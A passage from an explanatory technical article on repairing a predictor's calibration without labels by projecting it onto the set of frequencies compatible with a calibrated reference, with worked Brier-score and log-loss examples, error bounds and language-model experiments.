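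For other losses, the only change is that the product 2(h − b)(t − h) becomes (g(h) − g(b))(t − h), where g is minus the slope of the curve of lowest expected loss. For log loss, g is the log-odds. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) lists the resulting "three-point identity" among the standard properties of Bregman divergences. As before, the small step from H towards T shows that the average of these products isn't negative.

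Subtracting D(T, H) from both sides of the inequality shows that the loss falls by at least D(H, P). We can compute this guaranteed gain without labels because it doesn't involve T.

The bound is exact. The projection H lies in the reference-compatible set, so some admissible outcome distribution has H as its true frequencies. Under that distribution, D(T, H) is 0 and the loss falls by exactly D(H, P). Because H contains the correct frequencies there, any other map has a higher expected loss under the same distribution and so cannot guarantee as large a reduction.

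**If the predictors are mutually calibrated, no remapping can safely improve the primary.** In that case, the primary is calibrated under some admissible distribution. Błasiok and colleagues showed that remapping a calibrated predictor's reports can't lower a strictly proper loss, and any nontrivial change would raise it under that distribution. So the only map that never does harm leaves every report unchanged. If the predictors aren't mutually calibrated, P lies outside the set, so H differs from P and D(H, P) is positive.

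The task in the first section was to find a map that never raises the loss and lowers it under at least one admissible distribution. The last two steps imply that if any such map exists, the projection lowers the loss under every admissible distribution.

### Older uses of the same argument

The geometry applies beyond calibration, whenever the truth lies in a known convex set and the forecast lies outside it. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) applied it to forecasts that break the laws of probability, a subject Bruno de Finetti had begun to study with squared error.

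One of their examples gives a probability of 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. For concreteness, let the events be rain tomorrow morning and rain at any time tomorrow. A coherent forecast can't give the first a higher probability than the second, and the closest coherent forecast gives 75% to both. We can compare the total squared error of the two forecasts in every possible case:

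| What happens | 95% and 55% | 75% and 75% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the morning | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Rain only later | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared distance between the forecasts is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the smallest fall in the table. The improvement here is certain in each case and needs no second predictor, because the set follows from logic alone. With a reference predictor, the improvement is an average over many cases.

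Mohri and colleagues use the same approach to make a language model consistent. They project the model onto the set of models that give the same distribution of answers to a question and to its paraphrases. Their basic result assumes that the ideal model is consistent in this way, so the truth lies inside the set. Kong and colleagues instead rely on the reference's calibration to place the truth inside their set.

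### The investment example

The primary reports 10% or 70%, each for half of the investments, and the reference-compatible set contains all pairs of frequencies that add up to 100%. On a graph, this set is a straight line, and for the Brier score we move the primary's pair to the nearest point on it. This adds 10 percentage points to each report, so 10% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%. The guaranteed gain is the average of the squared changes, 0.1² and 0.1², which is 0.01.

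In this example the Brier score falls by exactly 0.01, whatever the truth is:

| True frequency behind 10% | True frequency behind 70% | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The gain is constant because the projection lies in the interior of a line segment, so we can move from it in either direction along the segment. C can't be negative for a truth on either side of the projection, but its values on the two sides have opposite signs, so it must be 0. We therefore know exactly how much the repair will improve the Brier score, even though the score after the repair could be anything from 0.04 to 0.64.

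Someone with labels could improve the model more than the projection does. If the true frequencies are 15% and 85%, as we assumed in the first section, the best possible map lowers the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.1275, while the projection lowers it to 0.13. If the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, the best map lowers the score from 0.65 to 0, while the projection still lowers it by only 0.01.

If the reference always reports the same probability, we repair the primary by adding one number to all of its reports so that their average matches the reference. The guaranteed gain is the square of that number. This rule changes only if a report would go below 0% or above 100%. For example, if the primary reported 10% and 95% and the reference always reported 60%, adding 7.5 points to each would push the upper report above 100%. The projection is instead 20% and 100%, which still averages 60%.

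Moving the reports only halfway to the projection still gives at least three quarters of the guaranteed gain in Brier score, by the same algebra. The halfway reports of 15% and 75% lower the Brier score by 0.0075, compared with 0.01 for the full projection.

### The repair depends on the loss

To lower log loss instead, we need a different measure of distance. With a constant reference, we then add the same amount to the log-odds of every report, rather than to the probabilities. The log-odds of 10% and 70% are −2.197 and 0.847. The new reports must add up to 100%, so their log-odds must be equal and opposite. Adding 0.675 to both gives −1.522 and 1.522, which correspond to 17.9% and 82.1%.

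The correction is guaranteed to lower average log loss by about 0.034 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). As with the Brier score, the gain is the same under every admissible truth. For example, if the 10% investments never double and the 70% investments always do, log loss rises by 0.092 on the 10% reports and falls by 0.159 on the 70% reports, so the average still falls by about 0.034.

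A guarantee for one loss doesn't carry over to another, even when the repairs are similar. Here the repair for the Brier score gives 20% and 80%, and the repair for log loss gives 17.9% and 82.1%. If the true frequency behind the 10% reports is above about 43%, the log loss repair makes the Brier score worse. In the extreme case, where the true frequency is 100% behind the 10% reports and 0% behind the others, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.674. The Brier repair does lower log loss in this example, but the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.008 nats, compared with 0.034 for the log loss repair.

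So we have to choose the loss before we repair the model, and Kong and colleagues say that no single map is optimal for all proper losses. Mohri and colleagues study a compromise for their own projections, which chooses the point of the set whose largest divergence from the primary, over several losses, is as small as possible. They show that this compromise can lose the guarantee. They also prove impossibility results which suggest that a guarantee for a whole family of losses at once would require very restrictive assumptions.

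### The disagreement example

When the two predictors disagree on 60% of all cases, the true frequency is between 40% and 80% behind the primary's 20% reports, and 1 minus that frequency behind its 80% reports. The closest point to 20%/80% is therefore the end of the range, at 40%/60%. The guaranteed gain in Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04, but the actual gain is usually larger:

| True frequency behind 20% | True frequency behind 80% | Brier score before | Brier score after | Gain |
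|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Because the projection is at the end of the segment, the truth can lie only on one side of it, and moving in that direction takes it further from the primary's reports. For any strictly proper loss, the divergence grows as the truth moves away from the primary's reports, so in this case the closest point, which gives the repaired values, is 40%/60% whichever loss is used. For log loss, the guaranteed gain is about 0.105 nats.

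The more the predictors disagree, the more the repair changes the primary's reports. For m between 0.4 and 0.8, it turns 20% into m − 0.2, with a guaranteed gain of (m − 0.4)². At m = 0.8, the primary's 20% becomes 60% and its 80% becomes 40%, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression never reverse the order of reports.

In both examples, the guaranteed gain is the square of MinECE, the previous section's measure of the size of a contradiction. MinECE is 0.1 in the investment example and 0.2 in this one. For yes/no events, the guaranteed gain in Brier score is never smaller than this square. This is because the average absolute distance between the primary's reports and any point of the reference-compatible set is at least MinECE, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The guaranteed gain can exceed the square of MinECE if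 the repair moves some reports much further than others.

### What can still be wrong after the repair

The repaired predictor is compatible with the reference, but it needn't be calibrated. In the investment example, the true frequencies behind the new reports of 20% and 80% could be 100% and 0%. The average gap between report and truth would then be 0.8, the same as before the repair. Running the method again with the same reference wouldn't help, because the new reports no longer contradict it.

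The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so predictions for some groups can get worse. Suppose the investments with a 10% report do double 10% of the time, so those with a 70% report double 90% of the time. The repair changes the correct 10% to 20%, which raises the Brier score by 0.01 in that half of the cases. It also changes 70% to 80%, which lowers the score by 0.03 in the other half. Without labels, we can't tell which half got worse.

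For the same reason, expected calibration error can rise while the Brier score falls. Kong and colleagues don't give an example of this, but it is easy to construct one. Suppose the primary reports 30% in nine tenths of the cases, where the true frequency is also 30%, and 20% in the remaining tenth, where the true frequency is 70%. The event then happens in 0.9 · 30% + 0.1 · 70% = 34% of all cases, so a reference that always reports 34% is calibrated. The primary's reports average only 29%, and the projection for the Brier score adds 5 points to each of them:

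| Share of cases | True frequency | Old report | New report | Old gap | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The average gap rises from 0.05 to 0.09, while the Brier score falls by 0.0025, which is the guaranteed gain of 0.05². The Brier score falls because it squares the gaps, so reducing one large gap from 0.50 to 0.45 outweighs many new gaps of 0.05. ECE rises because it averages absolute gaps, and nine times as many cases moved 5 points away from the truth as moved 5 points towards it.

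ECE has its own problems as the target of a guarantee. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2026), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, point out that under the previously known calibration measures, a predictor can score better on a finite sample by reporting something other than the true probabilities. For example, suppose the true chance of rain is 60% on one day and 40% on another, independently. A forecaster who reports these numbers has an expected ECE of 0.48, because each report forms its own group with a single outcome. If she reports 50% for both days, her expected ECE falls to 0.24, because the two days form one group, and one wet day and one dry day would match her forecasts perfectly. Under a strictly proper loss, the true probabilities would have the lower expected penalty.

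The projection can also lower accuracy. Suppose the primary reports 45% in nine tenths of cases, where the event happens 45% of the time, and 20% in the rest, where it always happens. A calibrated constant reference would report 50.5%, while the primary averages 42.5%, so the projection adds 8 points to each report. This lowers the Brier score by 0.0064, but it also raises the 45% reports to 53%. Anyone who predicts "yes" above 50% now does so in nine tenths of cases and is wrong in 55% of them. Accuracy falls from 49.5% to 40.5%.

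Finally, the theorem treats the shares p(a, b) as known. In practice we estimate them from unlabelled cases, and if there are too few, the estimated set can exclude the true frequencies even when the reference is perfectly calibrated. Kong and colleagues list this as a limitation and mention that rare events are particularly difficult. The map also applies only to new cases that resemble the sample. If the 10% reports become more common, or the reference starts to disagree with them more often, the true frequencies behind the primary's reports may change, and we would need to recompute the set from a new unlabelled sample.

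## Choosing the reference, and how wrong it may be

The guarantee in the previous section depends on the reference being calibrated, which unlabelled data can't confirm. No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so we need to know how large the reference's error can be before the repair does harm.

### What the assumption says

Kong and colleagues assume that the reference is calibrated at every report it makes. If it makes 100 different reports, the repair relies on 100 separate assumptions.

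A low ECE is much weaker evidence than this, partly because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a reference predicts 61% and 69% equally often, and the event happens 69% of the time when it predicts 61% and 61% of the time when it predicts 69%. If both predictions fall into the same bin, ECE is 0.

With language models, researchers usually also pool the different answers. If a model reports "A, 60%" and "B, 60%" equally often, and is right 80% of the time with A and 40% with B, ECE is again 0 although both confidences are wrong. This can easily happen, because language models tend to prefer some option letters regardless of the options' content. To remove this preference, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, subtract each letter's average log-probability before reading off a model's confidence.

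The reference must also be calibrated on the population that the unlabelled cases come from. For example, a reference that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, is calibrated on an even mixture of the two. If our unlabelled questions are all hard, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Kong and colleagues' experiments have a mild mismatch of this kind. They apply the map to MMLU-Redux, a subset of the MMLU benchmark whose makers tried to remove ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. MMLU-Redux has no validation set, so they learn the map on 1,531 validation questions from the original MMLU.

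Finally, the reference must be calibrated for the same definition of a correct outcome that we want the model to use. This matters when annotators disagree. If 70% of doctors would call a skin lesion benign, the right probability of "benign" is 100% for predicting the majority's verdict and 70% for predicting a randomly chosen doctor's.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show how far apart these can be. They built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. Annotators agree about two of the clusters and split 70/30 on the third. They trained a small network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, also with majority labels:

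| ECE measured against | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| Labels from random annotators | 6.26% | 9.64% |

Every example in the disputed cluster has the same majority label, so more confidence in that label always lowers the loss on majority labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident and moved its predictions further from the 70/30 split.

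Tao and colleagues found the same problem with real annotators. The CIFAR-10H dataset has about 51 human labels for each photograph. For one image classifier, the ECE against individual annotators was 4.3% when the temperature was fitted to majority labels and 1.5% when it was fitted to all the human labels. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, one language model's ECE was 10.6% with majority labels and 3.2% with all the labels.

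A reference calibrated on majority labels isn't calibrated for individual judgements. Anyone who collects labels to check a reference should collect the kind they want to predict. For individual judgements this needn't cost more, because Tao and colleagues found that one label per case, from a randomly chosen annotator, worked about as well as the full set.

### Simple references

**A known base rate.** The simplest reference always predicts the event's overall frequency. We then assume only one number, which we may have from past records and can easily check. With 400 labels, the standard error of an observed frequency near 50% is 2.5 percentage points. But as we saw in the investment example, a constant reference can only reveal errors in the primary's average prediction.

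**A uniform guess.** For multiple-choice questions, we can build a reference that is certain to be calibrated. We shuffle each question's options before giving them to the primary, and the reference assigns every position the same probability. With four options and one correct answer, that answer lands in each position a quarter of the time.

This reference contradicts the primary only if the primary favours some positions. Suppose the primary picks position A in 40% of all questions, always with 90% confidence. If it were calibrated, A would be correct in at least 36% of all questions, but the shuffling has fixed this figure at 25%. A primary that picks all four positions equally often would pass even if it always reported 99% confidence and was right only half of the time. Calibration would then require A to be correct in at least 24.75% of all questions, which is less than 25%. Kong and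 colleagues use the uniform guess as a control in their experiments, where it reduces ECE much less than a base model does.

**Simple statistical models.** A table of past frequencies, such as the share of patients with a disease in each age group, is calibrated on the data it came from and, if the groups are large, nearly calibrated on new patients from the same population. Because it assigns different probabilities to different patients, it can contradict the primary in more ways than a single base rate can. Logistic regression on a few features is another option, but it can be badly miscalibrated if the true probabilities don't follow its curve, as we saw in the first section.

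Kong and colleagues suggest structured models of this kind and VADER, a rule-based system that scores the sentiment of social media posts. They test neither, and I wouldn't treat simplicity as evidence of calibration. Scores from hand-written rules needn't match how often outcomes occur, and a table from one hospital can be wrong at another.

For all of these candidates, a reference with more distinct reports can reveal more about the primary, but more claims have to be true. We can reduce the number of claims by merging some of the reference's reports, as we did with the primary's in the test for contradictions. Merging never increases the reference's average calibration error, since errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example with 61% and 69%, the merged report of 65% is exactly right. But merging also enlarges the reference-compatible set, so the guaranteed gain shrinks or stays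 the same.

### Base language models

Kong and colleagues mainly use a base language model as the reference for its own instruction-tuned version. They trace the idea to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which found that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training.

One theoretical reason to expect base models to be calibrated is that pre-training minimises log loss on the next token (a word or part of a word), and log loss is proper. This suggests calibration for single tokens, but it isn't obvious that calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that it often does. They sample many answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

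Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence by this measure is 70%. Its loss on these questions would fall if it made every wording of its top answer slightly less probable. If this adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The claim that pre-training finds all the easy adjustments has only partial theoretical support. It would also have to hold on each set of test questions separately, not just on average over the training text.

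The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. It plausibly can when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer depends on a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but not when they reason step by step. They had no reason to expect calibration after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, because that training no longer minimises log loss.

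Their experiments supported this. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models that reasoned first weren't, and neither were instruction-tuned models in any format.

In the experiments of Kong and colleagues, the base models answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which is the favourable case. They had lower ECE than their instruction-tuned versions in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. These are the figures for six of them:

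| Model | MMLU-Redux, base | MMLU-Redux, instruct | CommonsenseQA, base | CommonsenseQA, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.135 | 0.169 |

The exception to good calibration is Ministral's base model on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. Its ECE there is 0.135, about the same as that of Qwen's instruction-tuned model. So a base model can be poorly calibrated even when it answers short multiple-choice questions directly.

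A well-calibrated base model can also be uninformative. Llama's base model has the lowest ECE in both base columns, yet Kong and colleagues regard Llama as their failure case because simpler methods reduced the primary's ECE further. They attribute this to the base model's many low-confidence reports, which constrain the primary only weakly.

It also matters which version of a model we are using. Sumit and colleagues report that their "base model", Qwen3-1.7B, answers 57% of questions correctly with a mean confidence of 96%, and has an ECE of 0.39. This looks like strong evidence against base models. But they use "base" for the model they start from, with its reasoning mode switched off, and it appears to be a post-trained one. (In the Qwen3 family, pre-trained-only models have "Base" in their names, like the Qwen3-8B-Base that Kong and colleagues use.)

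Further training can also spoil a model's calibration. Sumit and colleagues corrected Qwen3-1.7B's calibration with a fitted temperature, then trained the model for five rounds on its own answers. Accuracy hardly changed, but with the same temperature, mean confidence was now about 5 points above accuracy. We need to check a base model's calibration again after any fine-tuning, even light fine-tuning.

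### Choosing between two models with a few labels

Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample if we don't know which of two models is better calibrated. They don't use these labels to learn the map. To find out how many labels this takes, they ran a simulation on benchmarks for which they had all the answers:

1. Choose a sample size N from a list that runs from 10 to 1,000.
2. Draw 1,000 random samples of N questions, and compute the ECE of the base model and of the instruction-tuned model on each.
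3. Find the smallest N at which the base model has the lower ECE in at least about 97.5% of the samples.

They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with different random seeds and averaged the results:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 110 | 159 | 197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 49 | 78 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 126 | 750 |

In eight of the nine settings, fewer than 200 labels were enough. The exception is again Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the two models have similar ECE. All 1,000 repetitions there gave 750 labels, but the sample sizes tested jump from 500 to 750, so the true threshold could be anywhere in between.

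These numbers are useful for planning, but they describe pairs of models where we already know the base model is better. Someone with a new pair has only one sample and doesn't know whether that pair needs 50 labels or 750. Even if the two models are equally well calibrated, one will have the lower ECE in the sample by chance.

A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how well calibrated the better model is. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might report 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% on ten questions each. Its true calibration error is 0, but its expected ECE on these 50 questions is about 0.10, because the observed frequency in each group of ten differs by chance from the reported probability. The check can therefore show that the base model is better calibrated than the primary, but not that the base model is calibrated, which the theorem assumes.

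With 200 labels, we could also fit a temperature to the primary directly and skip the reference. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work that found temperature scaling performs poorly with limited labels. But it has only one parameter, so I'd want to see a direct fit compared with the reference method before using the labels just to choose a reference.

### When the reference is wrong

In the investment example, the reference always reports 50%, and the repair adds 10 points to the primary's reports of 10% and 70%. Let p be the true share of investments that double in value. Whatever the frequencies behind the two reports are, the Brier score falls by

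0.2p − 0.09

At p = 0.5 the gain is the guaranteed 0.01. At p = 0.45 it is 0, and below that the repair makes the primary worse. At p = 0.4 the primary's average was already correct, and the repair raises the Brier score by 0.01.

We can also write the fall as (p − 0.4)² − (p − 0.5)², so the repair helps if the true base rate p is closer to the reference's 50% than to the primary's average of 40%. The reference therefore doesn't have to be perfect. If p is above 0.5, the gain is even larger than it would be if the reference were exactly right.

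In general, it isn't enough for the reference to be better calibrated than the primary, although Kong and colleagues say the method could exploit such a relative advantage in their experiments. Suppose investments with a 10% report double 30% of the time, and those with a 70% report double 54% of the time. Then p is 0.42, and the calibration error is 0.08 for the reference and 0.18 for the primary, but the repair still raises the Brier score by 0.006.

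The repair fails here because a constant reference can correct only the primary's average error, and the primary's two errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the average. With enough labels, the few-label check would lead users to choose this reference, and the repair would still do harm.

### The theorem for an imperfect reference

Theorem C.1 of Kong and colleagues bounds the damage. It says that

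fall in loss ≥ A − B · √ε

A is the guaranteed gain from the previous section. B measures how far the repair moves the primary's reports. ε is the reference's calibration error, which we compute by summing the absolute errors over all outcomes and averaging over the reference's reports.

For yes/no events and the Brier score, we can write this more simply. Let r be the root mean square of the changes that the repair makes to the primary's reports, so that A is r². Let e be the average absolute gap between the reference's reports and the true frequencies behind them. Then ε is 2e (the errors for "yes" and "no" are equal), B is √2 · r, and the theorem becomes

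fall in Brier score ≥ r² − 2r · √e

The proof starts from the same algebra as before. As above, b is a primary report, h(b) its repaired value and t(b) the true frequency behind it. If the reference is wrong, the true frequencies may lie outside the reference-compatible set, and the argument that used convexity no longer applies to them directly. Kong and colleagues therefore bring in another list of frequencies, s(b), that does belong to the set. For the Brier score, the fall in loss is then the sum of three terms:

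- **The geometric gain**, which is A.
- **The compatibility bonus**, which is twice the average of (h − b)(s − h). It can't be negative, for the same reason as C in the previous section's proof.
- **The miscalibration risk**, which is twice the average of (h − b)(t − s). It can have either sign.

This works for any s in the set, but to bound the last term we want an s that is close to the truth. To find one, imagine changing just enough outcomes to make the reference calibrated. If the reference reports 50% and the event happens in 45% of the cases, we turn "no" into "yes" in 5% of all cases. In general, we need to change a share e of all outcomes. The reference is calibrated for the changed outcomes, so the new frequencies behind the primary's reports belong to the set, and we can use them as s. Since we changed only a share e of the outcomes, the average of |t − s| over all cases is at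 most e. (This is Equation 16 in the paper, for yes/no events.)

In the investment example, the compatibility bonus is 0, as C was. The miscalibration risk is 2 · 0.1 · (p − 0.5). Adding the geometric gain of 0.01 gives 0.2p − 0.09 again.

The decomposition is exact, but the theorem's final bound is very loose. In this example r is 0.1 and e is |p − 0.5|, so the theorem guarantees a fall of at least 0.01 − 0.2 · √e. That bound is positive only if p is within 0.0025 of 0.5, but the repair helps for every p above 0.45.

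The square root makes the bound loose when errors are small. Kong and colleagues bound the miscalibration risk using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which involves the average of (t − s)². They then replace this average with the average of |t − s|, which is never smaller when t − s is between −1 and 1, but is far larger when the errors are small. If the gap is 0.01, its square is 0.0001, so the replacement makes the bound on that average a hundred times larger.

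### A sharper bound

We can avoid this loss by using a different inequality at the last step. Kong and colleagues don't state the resulting bound, but it follows from their Equation 16. The average of a product can't exceed the largest size of one factor times the average size of the other (a case of Hölder's inequality). Let M be the largest change that the repair makes to any of the primary's reports. Then the average of (h − b)(t − s) is between −M · e and M · e, and therefore

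fall in Brier score ≥ r² − 2M · e

In the investment example, both reports change by 0.1, so the bound is 0.01 − 0.2e. It is positive if p is within 0.05 of 0.5, and for p below 0.5 it equals the actual change:

| True base rate p | Actual fall in Brier score | Bound from Theorem C.1 | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.030 | −0.053 | −0.010 |
| 55% | 0.020 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
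| 49.9% | 0.0098 | 0.0037 | 0.0098 |
| 48% | 0.006 | −0.018 | 0.006 |
| 45% | 0 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.010 | −0.053 | −0.010 |

The difference matters if we want to check the reference with labels. The linear bound's margin is 5 points, and near 50%, about 400 labels give a standard error of half that. Reducing the standard error to half the theorem's margin would take about 160,000 labels.

For the Brier score on yes/no events, the linear bound always allows a larger error than the theorem does. The theorem guarantees an improvement if e is below r²/4, and the linear bound guarantees one if e is below r²/(2M). No report can change by more than 1, so M is at most 1 and the second limit is at least twice the first. The second limit is much larger still when all the changes are small.

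In the disagreement example with m = 0.6, the repair moves every report by 0.2, so r² is 0.04. The theorem allows an average reference error of up to 0.01, and the linear bound allows up to 0.1. The larger limit is exact here too. If the reference is overconfident, so that the true frequencies behind its 20% and 80% reports are 30% and 70%, the improvement can vanish, and with any more overconfidence the repair can do harm.

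For other losses, we replace 2M with the largest change in g, the function from the previous section's proof (the log-odds, for log loss). In the investment example, this change is 0.675 and the guaranteed gain is 0.034, so the log-loss repair again tolerates an error of about 0.05. But the log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1. Raising a report from 0.1% to 10% changes the log-odds by 4.7, so if the repair makes even one such change, the bound allows a much smaller reference error. With more than two outcomes, the same argument gives the bound A − K · ε, where K is the largest change in any component of the gradient that Kong and colleagues use to define B.

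Neither bound directly covers their language-model experiments. They prove Theorem C.1 for reports of full distributions, while the experiments use answers with a confidence.

Both bounds also need an upper limit on e, which a comparison of two ECEs doesn't provide. To get one, we would have to estimate only one frequency for a constant reference, but a hundred for a base model that uses a hundred different reports, unless we merged the reports first. Even with five merged groups, a standard error of about 2.5 points in each would take up to 2,000 labels. Anyone with that many labels could use them to recalibrate the primary directly.

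## Running the repair on a language model's answers

In most of the examples so far, a report was a single probability. A language model answering a multiple-choice question gives a letter, and we can read off the probability it assigned to that letter. To repair such a model, we have to choose how to obtain this probability, which loss to lower, and how fine a grid of confidence levels to use. If the grid is too fine, the repair can make a calibrated model worse.

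Kong and colleagues ran the procedure on the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 models from the previous section, using each base model as the reference for its instruction-tuned version.

### Getting an answer and a confidence

The base model receives the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The probability it gives to "C" as the next token is its probability for option C. This method suits base models because they follow instructions poorly, which makes their written answers hard to interpret (*Look at the Text*, 2024).

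Instruction-tuned models usually write some reasoning before they answer, so the letter most probable as the first token may not be the one they choose. Wang, Ma and colleagues found in *My Answer is C* (2024) that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent these models' written answers. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt's format than those answers were.

Kong and colleagues therefore prompt the instruction-tuned model twice. They first have the model write its reasoning. They then filter this text, add it to the prompt followed by "So the final answer is", and read the model's probabilities for the next token.

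This gives the model's confidence after it has written out an argument for one answer, and that confidence is usually close to 100%. For example, Llama's instruction-tuned model has 71% accuracy and an ECE of 0.25 on MMLU-Redux. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 96%.

The next step is to renormalise the probabilities, because the software returns the 20 most probable next tokens and some of them aren't option letters. Suppose A has 60%, B has 15%, C has 5%, and tokens that aren't options have the other 20%. The options total 80%, so A's renormalised probability is 60% divided by 80%, or 75%, and the report is "A, 75%".

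Kong and colleagues then round each confidence to the nearest multiple of 0.01 and count how often each pair of reports occurs. They use 1,531 unlabelled questions for MMLU and MMLU-Redux, and 9,741 for CommonsenseQA. With four options, the confidence in the top answer can't be below 25%, so each model has 304 possible reports, which makes about 92,000 possible pairs. In a sample of 1,531 questions, at least 98% of those pairs never occur.

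### A loss for one answer and one confidence

We now need a loss that is lowest when the model gives the most probable answer together with its true probability. Kong and colleagues use the confidence loss,

(c − y)² − y

where c is the confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, the loss is −0.99 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. With 60% confidence, it is −0.84 and 0.36.

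If the chosen answer has a true probability of p, the expected loss is

(c − p)² − p²

The first term is lowest when c equals p. That leaves −p², which is lowest for the most probable answer. If the true probabilities of A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%, the report "A, 50%" has an expected loss of −0.25, compared with −0.09 for "B, 30%" and −0.05 for "B, 50%".

The loss comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which used the negative of the loss as a reward for training language models. The loss scores one answer and one confidence because listing and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical.

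Log loss would not work in place of the squared term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it could reward a model for giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct. An honest report would have an expected log loss of 0.69, or 0.19 after subtracting 0.5 for accuracy. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a loss of 0, which is lower and therefore better. The same problem arises whenever the best answer has a probability below about 65%. With the squared term, an honest report has an expected loss of −p², so a deliberately wrong answer never does better.

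Averaged over many questions, the confidence loss equals the Brier score of the confidences minus the accuracy. A guarantee for this loss therefore covers only that difference. If a map changes some answers, raising accuracy by 2 percentage points and the Brier score by 0.01, the loss falls by 0.01 even though the Brier score is worse. If the map leaves every answer unchanged, any fall in confidence loss is a fall in Brier score.

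### The projection for these reports

An answer with a confidence summarizes a full distribution. A summary is "elicitable" if some loss has its lowest expected value exactly when we report that summary correctly. For example, squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. The forecaster in the first section would report 1 under absolute error because an event with a probability of 70% has a median outcome of 1. Kong and colleagues extend their method to elicitable summaries in general, under some technical conditions.

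As in the test for contradictions, a report of "A, 60%" is calibrated if A is right 60% of the time and no other option is right more often. Each element of the reference-compatible set now assigns every primary report a full distribution over the options.

To measure how far such a distribution is from the primary's report, we compare the expected loss of the report with the lowest achievable expected loss. Let the primary report answer a with confidence c. Let h(a) be the probability of a under the candidate distribution, and h_max the probability of the most probable answer. The extra loss is

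(c − h(a))² + h_max² − h(a)²

The first term is the squared error of the confidence. The rest penalizes choosing an answer that isn't the most probable one. If the primary reports "A, 90%" and the candidate gives A 40% and B 50%, the extra loss is 0.25 + (0.25 − 0.16) = 0.34.

The projection minimises the average extra loss over all primary reports. The repaired report gives the most probable answer under the projection, with that answer's probability as the confidence, so the repair can change answers as well as confidences. The guarantee has the same form as for full distributions, except when two answers tie.

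### Why ties can require a random choice

Suppose the primary reports "will double, 90%" for half of the investments and "will double, 70%" for the other half, while a calibrated reference always reports "will double, 50%". The true frequencies of doubling in the two groups must then average 50%. Under the confidence loss, the projection is 50% for both groups, with a guaranteed gain of 0.10.

At 50%, "will double" and "won't double" are equally good answers. The obvious repair keeps the primary's answer and reports "will double, 50%" every time, but this repair loses the guarantee:

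| True frequency behind 90% | True frequency behind 70% | Gain from always answering "will double" | Gain from the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the investments to which the primary assigned higher confidence were the ones that doubled, so giving the same report for both groups discards that information.

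The random rule in the last column always answers "will double" in the first group. In the second group, it answers "will double" with 80% probability and "won't double" with 20%, always with 50% confidence. This preserves just enough of the difference between the groups to gain 0.10 whatever the truth is. Kong and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture always exists, and a second optimisation can find it.

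In their experiments, they skip this step and always take the first of the most probable answers. They justify this by noting that the top two probabilities were never exactly equal in the computed projections. But at the default grid step, the smallest gap between them was about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is close to the solver's strictest tolerance. The top probabilities may therefore be tied in some of the exact projections, and taking the first answer has no guarantee in those cases.

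### Solving the program and applying the map

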